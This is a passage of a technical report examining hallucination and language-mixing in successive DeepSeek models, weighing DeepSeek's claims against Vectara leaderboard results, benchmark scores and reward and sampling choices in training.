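All four models trained with both SFT and RL improved on both tests, while those trained with only one mostly got worse. Yao's team concludes that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination and that either alone tends to increase it.

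DeepSeek's own scores fit only part of this. R1-Zero was trained with RL and no SFT, yet it answered 30.3% of SimpleQA correctly, more than V3. During R1's training, the SimpleQA score fell after each round of SFT and rose after each round of RL. The tests also measure only how many answers are correct, so they don't separate confident falsehoods from other failures. In one of the team's examples, an RL-only model repeated itself until it ran out of space and never answered, which also counts as an error.

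Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reach the opposite conclusion, that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Because R1 had failed every question in this sample, the analysis doesn't show how often R1 goes wrong. On HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct one of two given answers, so a "hallucination" there is a wrong choice, not an invented statement.

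Li and Ng use a mathematical argument to attribute the hallucination to outcome rewards. If a model answers correctly with a small probability *p*, most of its responses earn no reward and give it nothing to learn from. The noise in each update, relative to the update's average size, is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), or about 10 when *p* is 1%. The model must therefore keep trying varied responses, which Li and Ng argue raises the risk of hallucination. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it has no signal to change. This explains why RL may fail to remove false answers, but it does not show that RL creates new ones or makes a model add true details to a summary.

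Their proposed remedy gives each sentence of the reasoning a score of 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. When a response reaches the right answer through a sentence that the evidence contradicts, training makes that sentence less likely instead of more likely. In smaller Qwen and Llama models, this reduced hallucination and improved mathematical reasoning, so better factuality need not weaken reasoning, at least at that scale.

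*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the disagreement between these two studies as unresolved. The results may differ partly because the tests did, since a model can recall more obscure facts and still be worse at choosing between two plausible answers.

A larger problem is that almost all of this research compares finished models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources for evidence that a specific change improves reasoning but makes a model less factual when everything else is held equal. They found none. Such a trade-off may still exist, but these comparisons could not isolate it because they changed data, rewards and optimisation together, as DeepSeek did between V3 and R1.

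DeepSeek could narrow down the cause for R1 by running a summarisation test on Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. This would show whether the additions became common after SFT on the 800,000 examples, after the final RL stage or earlier. DeepSeek published scores for all three models, but none of its 21 benchmarks tests whether a summary contains only information from its source.

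## DeepSeek-R1-0528: the claim of 45–50% fewer hallucinations, and tests of it

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, four months after R1, calling it a minor upgrade and publishing few details at first. The next evening, in a Chinese post on the messaging platform WeChat, it wrote that the new version hallucinated about 45–50% less than the old one in certain tasks. Vectara later tested both versions on summaries and found that the new one hallucinated 46% less, which is good support for that part of the claim. DeepSeek has never explained how it reduced hallucinations.

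### What DeepSeek claimed

Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) lists the tasks as rewriting and refining, summarizing, and reading comprehension. Liu and Jia (2025), in *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*, name the same three, while the news site GDN Online mentions only rewriting and summarizing. In all of these tasks the user supplies a text, so the claim is about staying within that text and does not cover questions that the model answers from memory.

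The 45–50% figure comes from the Chinese announcement. In the English model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, DeepSeek mentions only "a reduced hallucination rate". The wording in the Chinese change log (*更新日志*) is a little stronger than in the English one, with R1's hallucinations suppressed "to a very great extent" (极大程度) rather than "significantly", but there is no figure there either.

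Neither these documents nor the press accounts of the WeChat post give a test set, the rates before and after, or a method of counting. This leaves several things unclear:

- **The size of the benefit.** A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 2% are both reductions of 50%. The first spares a user 20 faulty summaries in every 100 and the second spares 2.
- **The unit.** Suppose 20 of R1's summaries each contain two unsupported statements, and 20 of R1-0528's each contain one. The number of unsupported statements has halved, but the number of faulty summaries is the same.
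- **The range.** The figures 45% and 50% could be results for different tasks, or DeepSeek could have rounded a single estimate.

The claimed reduction is also relative to the old R1, which had a high hallucination rate. Halving that rate would still leave R1-0528's well above the original V3's.

### What else changed in the update

R1-0528 has the same base model as R1. According to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, DeepSeek changed only the post-training. The R1 paper lists five limitations of R1, and hallucination is not among them. DeepSeek did not mention one of the five, language mixing, in its notes on this update. The table shows what DeepSeek reported about the other four.

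| Limitation of R1 | What DeepSeek reported for R1-0528 |
|---|---|
| Weak structured output and no use of tools | JSON output and function calling added |
| Too much reasoning on simple questions | No figure for simple questions; 23,000 tokens per AIME 2025 question, up from 12,000 |
| Sensitivity to prompts, with worse results when the prompt contains worked examples | System prompts now supported; no test with worked examples |
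| Little improvement over V3 in software engineering | 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 49.2% |

JSON is a standard format that other programs can read, and function calling lets a model request an action from another program, such as looking up a booking. On Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service, R1-0528 completed 53.5% of the airline tasks and 63.9% of the retail tasks. DeepSeek gives no Tau-Bench scores for the old R1, so these results don't show how much the model improved. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

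The gain on Aider, another coding benchmark, differs between two DeepSeek documents. Both list R1-0528's score as 71.6%, but the old R1's score is 53.3% in the model card and 57.0% in the English change log.

The extra reasoning made R1-0528 more accurate and more expensive to run. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%. Dividing tokens by correct answers gives about 17,000 tokens per correct answer for R1 and 26,000 for R1-0528. On 100 questions, R1-0528 would use 1.1 million more tokens than R1 and get 17.5 more answers right, or about 63,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

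AIME questions are hard, so these figures do not show whether R1-0528 still reasons too much about simple questions. They do suggest that its reasoning is less convenient to read than R1's. If R1-0528 revisits its conclusions as R1 did, a reader has nearly twice as much text to get through on a competition problem.

The scores also bear on the performance R1 lost when DeepSeek made its reasoning readable. R1 had scored below R1-Zero on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and on CNMO, the Chinese mathematics competition. R1-0528 scored 81.0% on GPQA, passing R1-Zero's 75.8%, and 86.9% on CNMO, just short of R1-Zero's 88.1%. Further post-training from the same base model therefore recovered most of the points R1 had lost.

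Part of the gain may come from the test conditions. DeepSeek says in the model card that it allowed all its models up to 64,000 tokens per response. But the old R1's scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 and CNMO are identical to those in the R1 paper, for which DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens. If DeepSeek copied the old scores instead of running the tests again, R1-0528 could use about twice as many tokens per response as the old R1.

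DeepSeek also fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba on R1-0528's chains of thought and named the result DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Like the earlier small models, it is separate from the full-size model.

### Vectara's test of both versions

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* for 12 August 2025 includes both versions of R1 and two versions of the V3 chat model. All the rates come from the same version of Vectara's detector, HHEM-2.1. Vectara published R1's rate before DeepSeek made the name `deepseek-reasoner` refer to R1-0528, so that rate is for the original model.

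| Model | Released | Writes a chain of thought | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | No | 3.9% | 88 words |
| R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 14.3% | 77 words |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | No | 8.0% | 79 words |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | 7.7% | 139 words |

The hallucination rate fell from 14.3% for R1 to 7.7% for R1-0528. This is a 46% reduction, within the 45–50% that DeepSeek claimed. Both versions summarised every passage, so R1-0528 did not lower its rate by refusing difficult ones.

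How much of this could be chance? Vectara sent 1,000 passages to each model and reports that it calculated the rates from the 831 that every model summarised. On 831 passages, 14.3% is about 119 flagged summaries and 7.7% is about 64. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.143 × 0.857 / 831 + 0.077 × 0.923 / 831) ≈ 0.0153,

or about 1.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 6.6, which runs from 3.6 to 9.6 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the whole fall.

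The percentage reduction, 46%, is less certain. The same counts give a 95% interval of about 28% to 60%, so the data fit DeepSeek's claim of 45–50%, but they would fit a reduction of a third almost as well.

Two details could change the interval slightly. The figure of 831 passages is doubtful, because no whole number of summaries out of 831 rounds to V3-0324's 8.0% (66 gives 7.9% and 67 gives 8.1%). Vectara may have used a larger set without updating its description. With 1,000 passages, the interval would be 3.9 to 9.3 points. The calculation also treats the two sets of summaries as independent, although both models summarised the same passages. If the models tend to hallucinate on the same passages, comparing them passage by passage would give a narrower interval.

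A more serious limitation is that Vectara published the passages along with the summaries, so a developer could use them to measure its progress or, less defensibly, to train a model. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did either. Vectara has since built a new leaderboard with an unpublished set of articles, and comparing the two R1 versions on it would avoid this doubt.

### Whether longer summaries explain the fall

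R1-0528's summaries were 80% longer than R1's, and only two other models on the leaderboard wrote longer ones. Shorter summaries give a model fewer chances to make an error, but they can't explain R1-0528's lower hallucination rate. Per 1,000 words of summary, Vectara flagged 1.9 of R1's summaries and 0.6 of R1-0528's, a fall of about 70%.

Longer summaries could have helped R1-0528 in other ways, though. Vectara's passages had a median length of about 217 words, according to Tamber's team, so a 139-word summary can keep much of the original wording. Copying is a safe way to avoid unsupported statements, but it makes for a poor summary, and Vectara had asked for a concise one.

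HHEM may also be less sensitive to an error in a longer text, because it gives each summary a single score. One added adjective might lower the score of a 50-word summary more than it would a 150-word summary's. Nobody seems to have tested this for R1-0528. A simple check would be to compare only summaries of similar length, or to have HHEM score each sentence separately.

Across the leaderboard, there is no simple link between summary length and hallucination. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the longest summaries, at 202 words, and had a hallucination rate of 16.1%. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 116 words and had a rate of 4.5%. Length alone is therefore less likely to account for R1-0528's improvement, though it could still have an effect within one family of models.

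### Comparison with V3 and other models

R1-0528's hallucination rate was still about twice that of the original V3, the chat model that DeepSeek had built from the same base. The gap was 3.8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.0.

By then, however, DeepSeek had replaced that chat model with V3-0324, whose rate was 8.0%, higher than R1-0528's by only two or three summaries out of 831. In June 2025, there was therefore no meaningful difference between the rates of DeepSeek's current reasoning and non-reasoning models.

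R1's hallucination rate was 10.4 points above V3's, but R1-0528's was 0.3 points below V3-0324's. Of this 10.7-point change, 6.6 points came from the improvement in R1 and 4.1 from the deterioration in the chat model, V3.

V3-0324 is also evidence about the cause of R1's hallucinations. It writes no chain of thought, yet it added unsupported content about twice as often as V3. Post-training can evidently make a model do this even if it doesn't reason before it answers. DeepSeek says the March update aligned V3's Chinese writing with R1's style. If DeepSeek did this with examples that R1 had written, V3-0324 could also have learned R1's tendency to add helpful details. This is speculation, and Vectara's passages are in English, but it fits Vectara's view that R1 "overhelps".

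DeepSeek compared R1-0528's overall performance with that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Vectara's test, o3 had a hallucination rate of 6.8%, too close to R1-0528's to separate the two, and a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6%. Several much cheaper models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, did better than all three, so strong reasoning is a poor guide to how faithfully a model summarises.

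At 7.7%, Vectara flagged about one R1-0528 summary in 13, compared with one in seven for R1. The rate may be different in DeepSeek's own app, where the instructions differ. Vectara told each model to use only the passage. DeepSeek's published prompt for answering from web search results lets R1-0528 follow a very brief factual answer with "one or two related sentences to enrich the content". The prompt's only warning against including material missing from the search results is in its advice on questions that ask for a list. This prompt could encourage additions that Vectara counts as hallucinations.

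### Which hallucinations disappeared

When Vectara reviewed the first R1, it found that most of the hallucinated summaries were benign, meaning that general knowledge supported the added statement. There appears to be no similar breakdown for R1-0528, so the 46% fall is hard to interpret.

If the same proportion, 72%, applied to all 119 of R1's flagged summaries, about 85 would be benign and 34 would contain something a reader might object to. R1-0528's 64 flagged summaries could be divided between these two groups in very different proportions.

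| Flagged summaries | Benign | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, estimated | 85 | 34 | 119 |
| R1-0528, if both kinds fell equally | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| R1-0528, if only benign ones fell | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| R1-0528, if all the others disappeared | 64 | 0 | 64 |

If only the benign additions became rarer, R1-0528 would be better at following the instruction to use only the passage, but no less likely to make false statements. If all the other hallucinations disappeared instead, the update would be more valuable than the headline figure suggests. The numbers are only illustrative, since Vectara's sample may have overstated the share that were benign.

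The closest thing to a breakdown is Yu, Liang and colleagues' study of security code review, in which R1-0528's most common hallucination was contradicting the code it had been given. The study did not include the old R1, so it can't show whether the update reduced such errors. DeepSeek's claim also doesn't cover code review.

Checking R1-0528's summaries would not be a large project. Vectara could repeat its earlier review with random summaries from both R1 models, hiding which model wrote each one. Including summaries that HHEM had passed would also show how many hallucinations it missed.

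### Tests outside summarisation

Most other results for both versions measure things that DeepSeek did not claim to have improved. DeepSeek reported the FRAMES and SimpleQA scores below in its model card. The SimpleBench scores come from Epoch AI's benchmark page *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | R1-0528 | Relation to DeepSeek's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | Questions that combine facts from several documents | 82.5% | 83.0% | Partly relevant |
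| SimpleQA | Short factual questions answered from memory | 30.1% | 27.8% | Outside the claim |
| SimpleBench | Trick questions about everyday situations | 31% | 41% | Outside the claim |

FRAMES is the closest of these to reading comprehension, the third task in the announcement. It has 824 questions, so a gain of 0.5 percentage points is about four questions and could easily be chance. The result is still only weak evidence against DeepSeek's claim, because FRAMES grades only the final answer, and a correct answer surrounded by invented details gets full credit.

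R1-0528 scored 2.3 points lower than R1 on SimpleQA. With about 4,300 questions, the rough 95% interval for the drop is 0.4 to 4.2 points, so the decline is probably real. But the score does not separate false answers from refusals, so R1-0528 might have hallucinated less despite scoring lower.

If R1 had given false answers to 60% of the questions and declined 9.9%, and R1-0528 had given false answers to 50% and declined 22.2%, their scores would still be 30.1% and 27.8%. DeepSeek would need to publish the rates of false answers and refusals separately to show whether this happened.

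The SimpleQA result is consistent with the WeChat post, but it contradicts a common shortened version of the claim, that R1-0528 hallucinates half as much in general. DeepSeek published nothing that supports so broad a statement, and its own score for the model's factual recall went down.

In *新版 DeepSeek-R1-0528 对比旧版区别在哪?*, the reseller 302.AI saw little change in hallucination between the old and new versions, but it tested this with only one question, about a made-up award, which both versions answered correctly.

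A broader test of the claim would cover all three tasks. FaithJudge, the language-model judge that Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara, would partly do this. Their leaderboard covers summarisation, question answering and turning data into text, and the judge is given examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. It would still leave out rewriting, which is the hardest of the three to score because annotators would have to decide when a more vivid phrase has become a new claim.

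### Why the rate fell

According to Zhitong Finance's account of the announcement, DeepSeek specifically optimised R1-0528 to reduce hallucination, so the reduction was not simply a side effect of better reasoning. DeepSeek says only that its method used more computing power and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" in post-training. That could mean new training data, a new reward, a change to GRPO or a longer run.

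One possible way to reduce hallucinations is to reward factual accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary RL reward based on checking the model's output against retrieved documents. For a summary, the output would be checked against the passage being summarized.

The earlier Weekly Idol example shows how such a reward could work. Suppose R1 writes four summaries of the passage, and two of them add that the show is South Korean. A helpfulness scorer gives those two 0.8 and the other two 0.6. Under GRPO, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so training makes the addition more likely. If every summary that the passage fully supports also earns a reward of 1, the totals become 0.8 with the addition and 1.6 without it. The advantages become −1 and +1, so training makes the addition less likely, although the helpfulness scorer still gives higher scores to summaries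 that include it.

The paper appeared in October 2025, five months after R1-0528, and nothing connects it with DeepSeek's method. There is also some evidence that DeepSeek did not use a reward of this kind. If a response loses the whole reward for one unsupported statement, training favors shorter responses, but R1-0528's summaries were much longer than R1's. DeepSeek would have needed something else, such as a stronger preference for detailed answers, to offset that effect.

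Filtering the training data is another possible explanation. DeepSeek had already removed mixed-language responses from the 800,000 examples used to train R1. It could also have run a hallucination detector over the summaries and rewritten texts in a new set of examples and removed the unfaithful ones. R1-0528 would then have learned from summaries with fewer unsupported additions, whatever their length.

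Longer reasoning might also have helped by giving the model more chances to check a draft against the passage. Vectara's leaderboard has some evidence for this from models with adjustable reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 4.9% at its minimal setting and 1.4% at its high setting, a difference too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 6.8% at its low setting to 5.1% at its high one, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with extended reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%).

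So more reasoning helps some models and makes no difference to others. R1-0528's reasoning is known to have doubled only on AIME questions. DeepSeek does not report how much the model reasons before writing a summary, and it may be very little.

The results do count against the idea that more reasoning always means more hallucination. In the R1-0528 update, DeepSeek put more computing power into post-training, the chains of thought on hard problems nearly doubled in length, and scores in mathematics and science rose sharply. Yet unsupported content in summaries fell by about half.

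SimpleQA scores are weak evidence about how R1-0528 was trained. The first R1's score fell after each round of SFT and rose after each round of RL, so if R1-0528 were just R1 with more RL of the same kind, its score should have stayed level or risen. Instead it fell by 2.3 points. New SFT data could explain the drop, and so could training that encouraged the model to admit ignorance, but the drop is too small to show which.

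The hallucination rate can also change without any training aimed at it, so a lower rate need not come from a particular reward or filter. The German company TNG combined the weights of R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528 into a model called R1T2 Chimera, without training it further. Vectara measured its hallucination rate at 5.5%, lower than that of any of the three original models. The difference from R1-0528 is small enough to be chance, but the rate is well below the first R1's 14.3%.

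DeepSeek could settle much of this by publishing results for intermediate versions of R1-0528, as it did for R1. Only the two finished models' weights are public, but outsiders could use them to run both models with an empty chain of thought, the test suggested earlier for R1. If R1-0528's advantage disappeared, that advantage would likely be due to longer or better checking during reasoning.

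## Language mixing and hallucination in DeepSeek-V3.1 and later models

DeepSeek's notes on R1-0528 did not mention language mixing, although the R1 paper had listed it among R1's limitations. After DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, users complained publicly about stray Chinese characters in their code. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus a month later to reduce both language mixing and stray characters. Hallucination rates became harder to compare across successive models because Vectara replaced its summarisation test in late 2025.

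### Questions in languages other than Chinese and English

The R1 paper warns that R1 may reason and answer in English when a question is in a language other than Chinese or English. For example, someone who asks a question in Thai could get a response entirely in English. Counting language switches within the response would not detect this, but for a reader who knows no English it is worse than a few foreign words in a Thai response.

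The language-consistency reward probably failed to prevent this because DeepSeek's RL questions were all in Chinese or English. English reasoning about a Thai question would have scored 0 for language, but RL included no such questions.

The closest measurement comes from the R3S experiments on small models, one of which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. After further training with a reward for accuracy alone, the models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. This suggests how strong the habit of reasoning in English can become, but the experiments did not measure how often R1 itself does it.

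Later models may do better. The training data described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes about 50,000 search tasks in "multiple languages", which the paper does not name. DeepSeek applied a language-consistency reward to tasks of this kind. On MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages, the base model of V3.2 scored 38.7% and that of V4-Pro 51.1%, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The newer model evidently has more knowledge in other languages, but MultiLoKo scores are based only on answers, so a model could score well and still reason in English.

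### Stray characters in V3.1

The character V3.1's users noticed most was 极 (*jí*, "extreme"). In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a programmer reports that 极 often appeared in file paths when V3.1 edited existing files. Even a request to add a few functions could trigger it. The programmer ticked the box saying the bug made Cursor unusable. On Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its weights, another user asked whether others had noticed the "extreme" problem, and six people reacted in agreement. In a later thread there, a user reports garbled output when the model made complicated calls to other software.

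A bilingual reader can still understand mixed phrases such as "相似 triangles", but a 极 in a file path is meaningless. If a model writes `src/极parser.py` instead of `src/parser.py`, the editor looks for a file that doesn't exist.

DeepSeek called the abnormal characters "occasional", which is compatible with the programmer's "often". If a stray character appears with probability *q* at each token, the chance of at least one in *n* tokens is

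1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, a rate invented for illustration. A chat reply of 300 tokens would then contain a stray character about 3% of the time, but an agent that writes 20,000 tokens while editing a project would produce at least one about 86% of the time. A fault that few chat users would notice could therefore ruin long coding sessions.

Nobody has established the cause, but one possible explanation is quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model needs less memory. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu reported seeing 极 in the middle of English text from a quantized version of R1-0528, mainly with prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. alexchenyu suspected that quantization had caused the model to produce the wrong token, possibly in place of one beginning with "St".

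Quantization could make the fault more frequent, but it probably does not fully explain it in V3.1. DeepSeek responded by releasing new weights, which suggests that it traced at least part of the problem to the model. If the R1-0528 report describes the same fault, V3.1 was not the only model affected.

R1's rewards would have been poorly suited to correcting stray characters in code. The language-consistency reward covers the chain of thought, not the code, and one stray character in 2,000 words lowers that reward by only 0.0005. An accuracy reward would penalise a character that broke a program, but not one in a comment. DeepSeek has not published V3.1's rewards, so it is unclear whether this reasoning applies to that model.

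### What changed in V3.1-Terminus

Only DeepSeek's English announcement claims that the update eliminated stray characters: "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). The English model card says that the update reduced language mixing and stray characters, and DeepSeek's Chinese note says that it eased (缓解) them.

None of these documents gives the bug's rate before or after Terminus. In the Cursor thread, the programmer writes that Terminus fixes the bug, but also asks Cursor to add the new model, so the claim may only repeat DeepSeek's announcement. *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro*, DataFunTalk's report on that announcement, also says that Terminus addresses the bug.

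A proper test would be simple because DeepSeek published the weights of both models. Someone could give both models the same few hundred long editing tasks and use a program to count the Chinese characters in the edited files. They could measure language mixing separately by counting language switches in the chains of thought, as Li and colleagues did for R1.

The programmer was using a version of Cursor from 22 September, the day DeepSeek released Terminus. DeepSeek updated its own app, website and API immediately, but people who used V3.1 through another company stayed on the old model until that company replaced it.

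DeepSeek also reported benchmark scores for both versions. The table shows eight of the twelve.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the English-language web | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same on the Chinese-language web | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| Terminal-bench | Completing tasks on a command line | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 66.0 | 68.4 |
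| LiveCodeBench | Writing short programs | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, without tools | 15.9 | 21.7 |

The Decoder describes the rise on BrowseComp and the fall on its Chinese version as a tradeoff. The scores don't show that discouraging mixed text made the model worse at working in Chinese, because DeepSeek changed the search agent's instructions and tools in the same update, which could have moved both scores. BrowseComp-zh also has only 289 questions, so the fall of 4.2 points is about 12 questions, with a rough 95% interval of plus or minus 8 points. The gain on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, is too large to be chance.

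Code with a stray 极 in the wrong place doesn't run, so if the fault had been common in short programs, removing it should have raised the LiveCodeBench score. The LiveCodeBench and Aider scores barely changed, so either the fault was rare in these tests or the update did little to fix it there. Scores rose on Terminal-bench and SWE-bench, which involve longer sessions with many file paths, but DeepSeek had also trained the coding agent further, so the gains may not have come from removing stray characters.

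The rise of nearly 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam has no obvious connection to language consistency or agents. DeepSeek probably made changes that it did not list in its release note, which is another reason not to attribute any of these differences to the language correction.

### Language consistency in V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek probably trained Terminus with a reward for language consistency. This is inferred from the V3.2 paper, which reports that Terminus and V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from the same month, had an identical post-training strategy, and that V3.2 kept V3.2-Exp's post-training pipeline. V3.2's rewards for reasoning and agent tasks include language consistency. It is unknown whether the original V3.1 was trained with a similar reward and, if so, why the problem still occurred.

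The table compares what DeepSeek has published about the measures it used against mixing in R1 with what it reports for later models.

| Measure | R1 | V3.2 | V4 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | Reasoning and general questions | Reasoning and agent tasks | None named |
| Cold-start data | Thousands of readable chains of thought | Prompts for combining reasoning with tools | None named |
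| Filter for mixed languages | Both rounds of SFT data | None named | None named |
| Sampling during RL | Lower temperature in the final stage | Least likely tokens excluded | No change named |

DeepSeek may have used the measure even where "None named" appears. It says little about rewards in its description of V4's post-training, and it says that it adapted V3.2's pipeline.

In V3.2, DeepSeek uses the term "cold start" for getting the model to call tools while it reasons, rather than for making its reasoning readable. The company had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning. It wrote instructions telling the model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning, and the model sometimes did this well enough for RL to build on.

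V3.2's language reward also applies to different tasks from R1's. For V3.2's general tasks, DeepSeek names only a generative reward model, a language model that scores each response against criteria written for that prompt. Those criteria could include language, but DeepSeek does not publish them.

#### How excluding unlikely words affects mixing

DeepSeek credits top-p sampling with helping to preserve language consistency in V3.2. This method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95% and the model has written "These two triangles are", it picks the next token only from the most likely candidates that together reach 95%.

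| Next word | Probability | Kept? | Probability after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar | 70% | Yes | 72.2% |
| congruent | 20% | Yes | 20.6% |
| equal | 7% | Yes | 7.2% |
| 相似 | 3% | No | 0% |

The model can't write 相似 ("similar"), so it can't be rewarded for a correct response that contains the word. In R1-Zero's training, however, rewarding a correct response made every word in it more likely, including any foreign words.

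DeepSeek must apply the same exclusions when it updates the model. GRPO compares the current model's probability for a word with the probability from the older model that generated it. If GRPO used the older model's probability after exclusion and the current model's probability before exclusion, the ratio for "similar" would be 70 / 72.2 = 0.97, even if the model had not changed. Similar errors would recur throughout a long response. Using the same list of permitted words for both models would give the correct ratio of 1.

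This method has a limit that DeepSeek does not discuss. Excluding unlikely words stops training from reinforcing rare language switches, but because training ignores those words, it does little directly to make them less likely. In the example, 相似 could still have a probability of about 3% after training, and it could appear if a user ran the model without top-p sampling. The language-consistency reward can't help with words that never appear in training either, so it only discourages switches common enough to survive the exclusion.

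#### How V4's training could pass mixing on or remove it

For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using SFT and then GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one model. The combined model wrote responses, and training moved its predictions at each token towards those of the relevant specialists.

The quantity that training reduces is the KL divergence introduced earlier, here measured from the combined model to a specialist:

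Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

The sum covers every possible next token, where *p* is the combined model's probability and *q* is the specialist's. Suppose the combined model gives 相似 a probability of 3% and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.1%. Treating all the other words as one group, the divergence is

0.03 · ln(0.03 / 0.001) + 0.97 · ln(0.97 / 0.999) ≈ 0.073.

It falls to zero if the combined model also gives 相似 a probability of 0.1%. DeepSeek compares the full list of probabilities, not just the probability of the word the model wrote, so training can make a foreign word less likely even where the model did not use it. GRPO with top-p sampling cannot do that directly.

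But the combined model can also learn mixing from the specialists. If the mathematics specialist gave 相似 a probability of 30%, training would push the combined model towards 30%. Language consistency in V4 therefore depends largely on how DeepSeek trained the specialists. The company says it kept GRPO's settings close to those of its earlier work, so a language reward at that stage would be unsurprising, but it does not confirm one in the paper.

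Neither paper reports how often the finished model mixes languages. The best evidence that the tendency persists is that DeepSeek still included the language consistency reward in V3.2, almost a year after R1. All of V3.2's specialists started from a base checkpoint, as R1 had, so none of them began with the corrections made to an earlier finished model. When DeepSeek left the reward out of its small-scale experiment, language consistency fell during RL. But DeepSeek could have kept the reward in V3.2 merely as a precaution, since calculating it takes little compute. Training V3.2 without the reward would show which explanation is right.

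### The length of the reasoning

A chain of thought written in one language can still be too long to read. DeepSeek addressed length separately, by including a length penalty in V3.2's rewards. On AIME 2025, V3.2 used about 16,000 tokens per question and answered 93.1% correctly, which is about 17,000 tokens per correct answer. This is a third less than R1-0528 and roughly the same as the first R1.

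DeepSeek also trained V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version with a weaker length penalty. It used 23,000 tokens per question on the same competition and scored 96.0%. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but it suggests that some of the extra length improves accuracy.

Repetition remains a problem in longer tasks. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 often checks its work redundantly when using tools, which can push a session past the model's 128,000-token limit. For V4, DeepSeek trained modes with different length penalties. The most thorough mode comes with an instruction to write out every intermediate step, alternative and rejected hypothesis, which probably produces more text than most readers want. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding, respondents still mentioned occasional overthinking.

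### Vectara's newer summarisation test

On Vectara's original leaderboard, the hallucination rate fell from 14.3% for R1 to 7.7% for R1-0528. The leaderboard's August 2025 edition appeared nine days before V3.1, so it can't show whether the improvement continued. By late 2025, many models had such low rates that the test no longer separated them well, and Vectara replaced it.

| | Original test | Newer test |
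|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 1,000 | More than 7,700 |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Availability | Published | Unpublished |
| Limit on the summary | "Concise", with no fixed limit | 20% of the original's length |

The new texts cover law, medicine, finance, technology and other subjects, and Vectara rates about half of them as high complexity. One text, from a signal processor's manual, describes which pins control how the processor starts up. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex texts than on simple ones, and generally on longer texts too.

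Rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a rate between 1.4% and 4.9% on the original test, depending on how much it reasoned, but over 10% on the newer one. Comparing scores across the two tests could likewise make a DeepSeek model appear to get worse even if it had improved.

The new test addresses some doubts about R1-0528's earlier result. Its texts are unpublished, so developers can't train on them. Its length limit also makes it harder to avoid errors by copying most of a passage. Under such a limit, R1-0528's average summary of 139 words would have been far too long for a typical passage in the original test. Vectara also now tells models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge, so adding that Weekly Idol is South Korean would break the instructions even though it is true.

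Vectara reports a hallucination rate above 10% for DeepSeek-R1, without saying which version it tested. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Vectara places "Deepseek-v3.2" not far behind. This was probably V3.2-Exp. Vectara described Gemini 3 Pro as having just come out, which dates the results to about November 2025, and DeepSeek did not release the final V3.2 until December.

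The gap between DeepSeek's models seems to have returned on the new leaderboard. On the original test, R1-0528 and the chat model V3-0324 had almost the same hallucination rate. If the R1 on the new leaderboard is R1-0528, longer and harder texts revealed a weakness that short passages did not. If it is the first R1, the result doesn't show whether the correction lasted.

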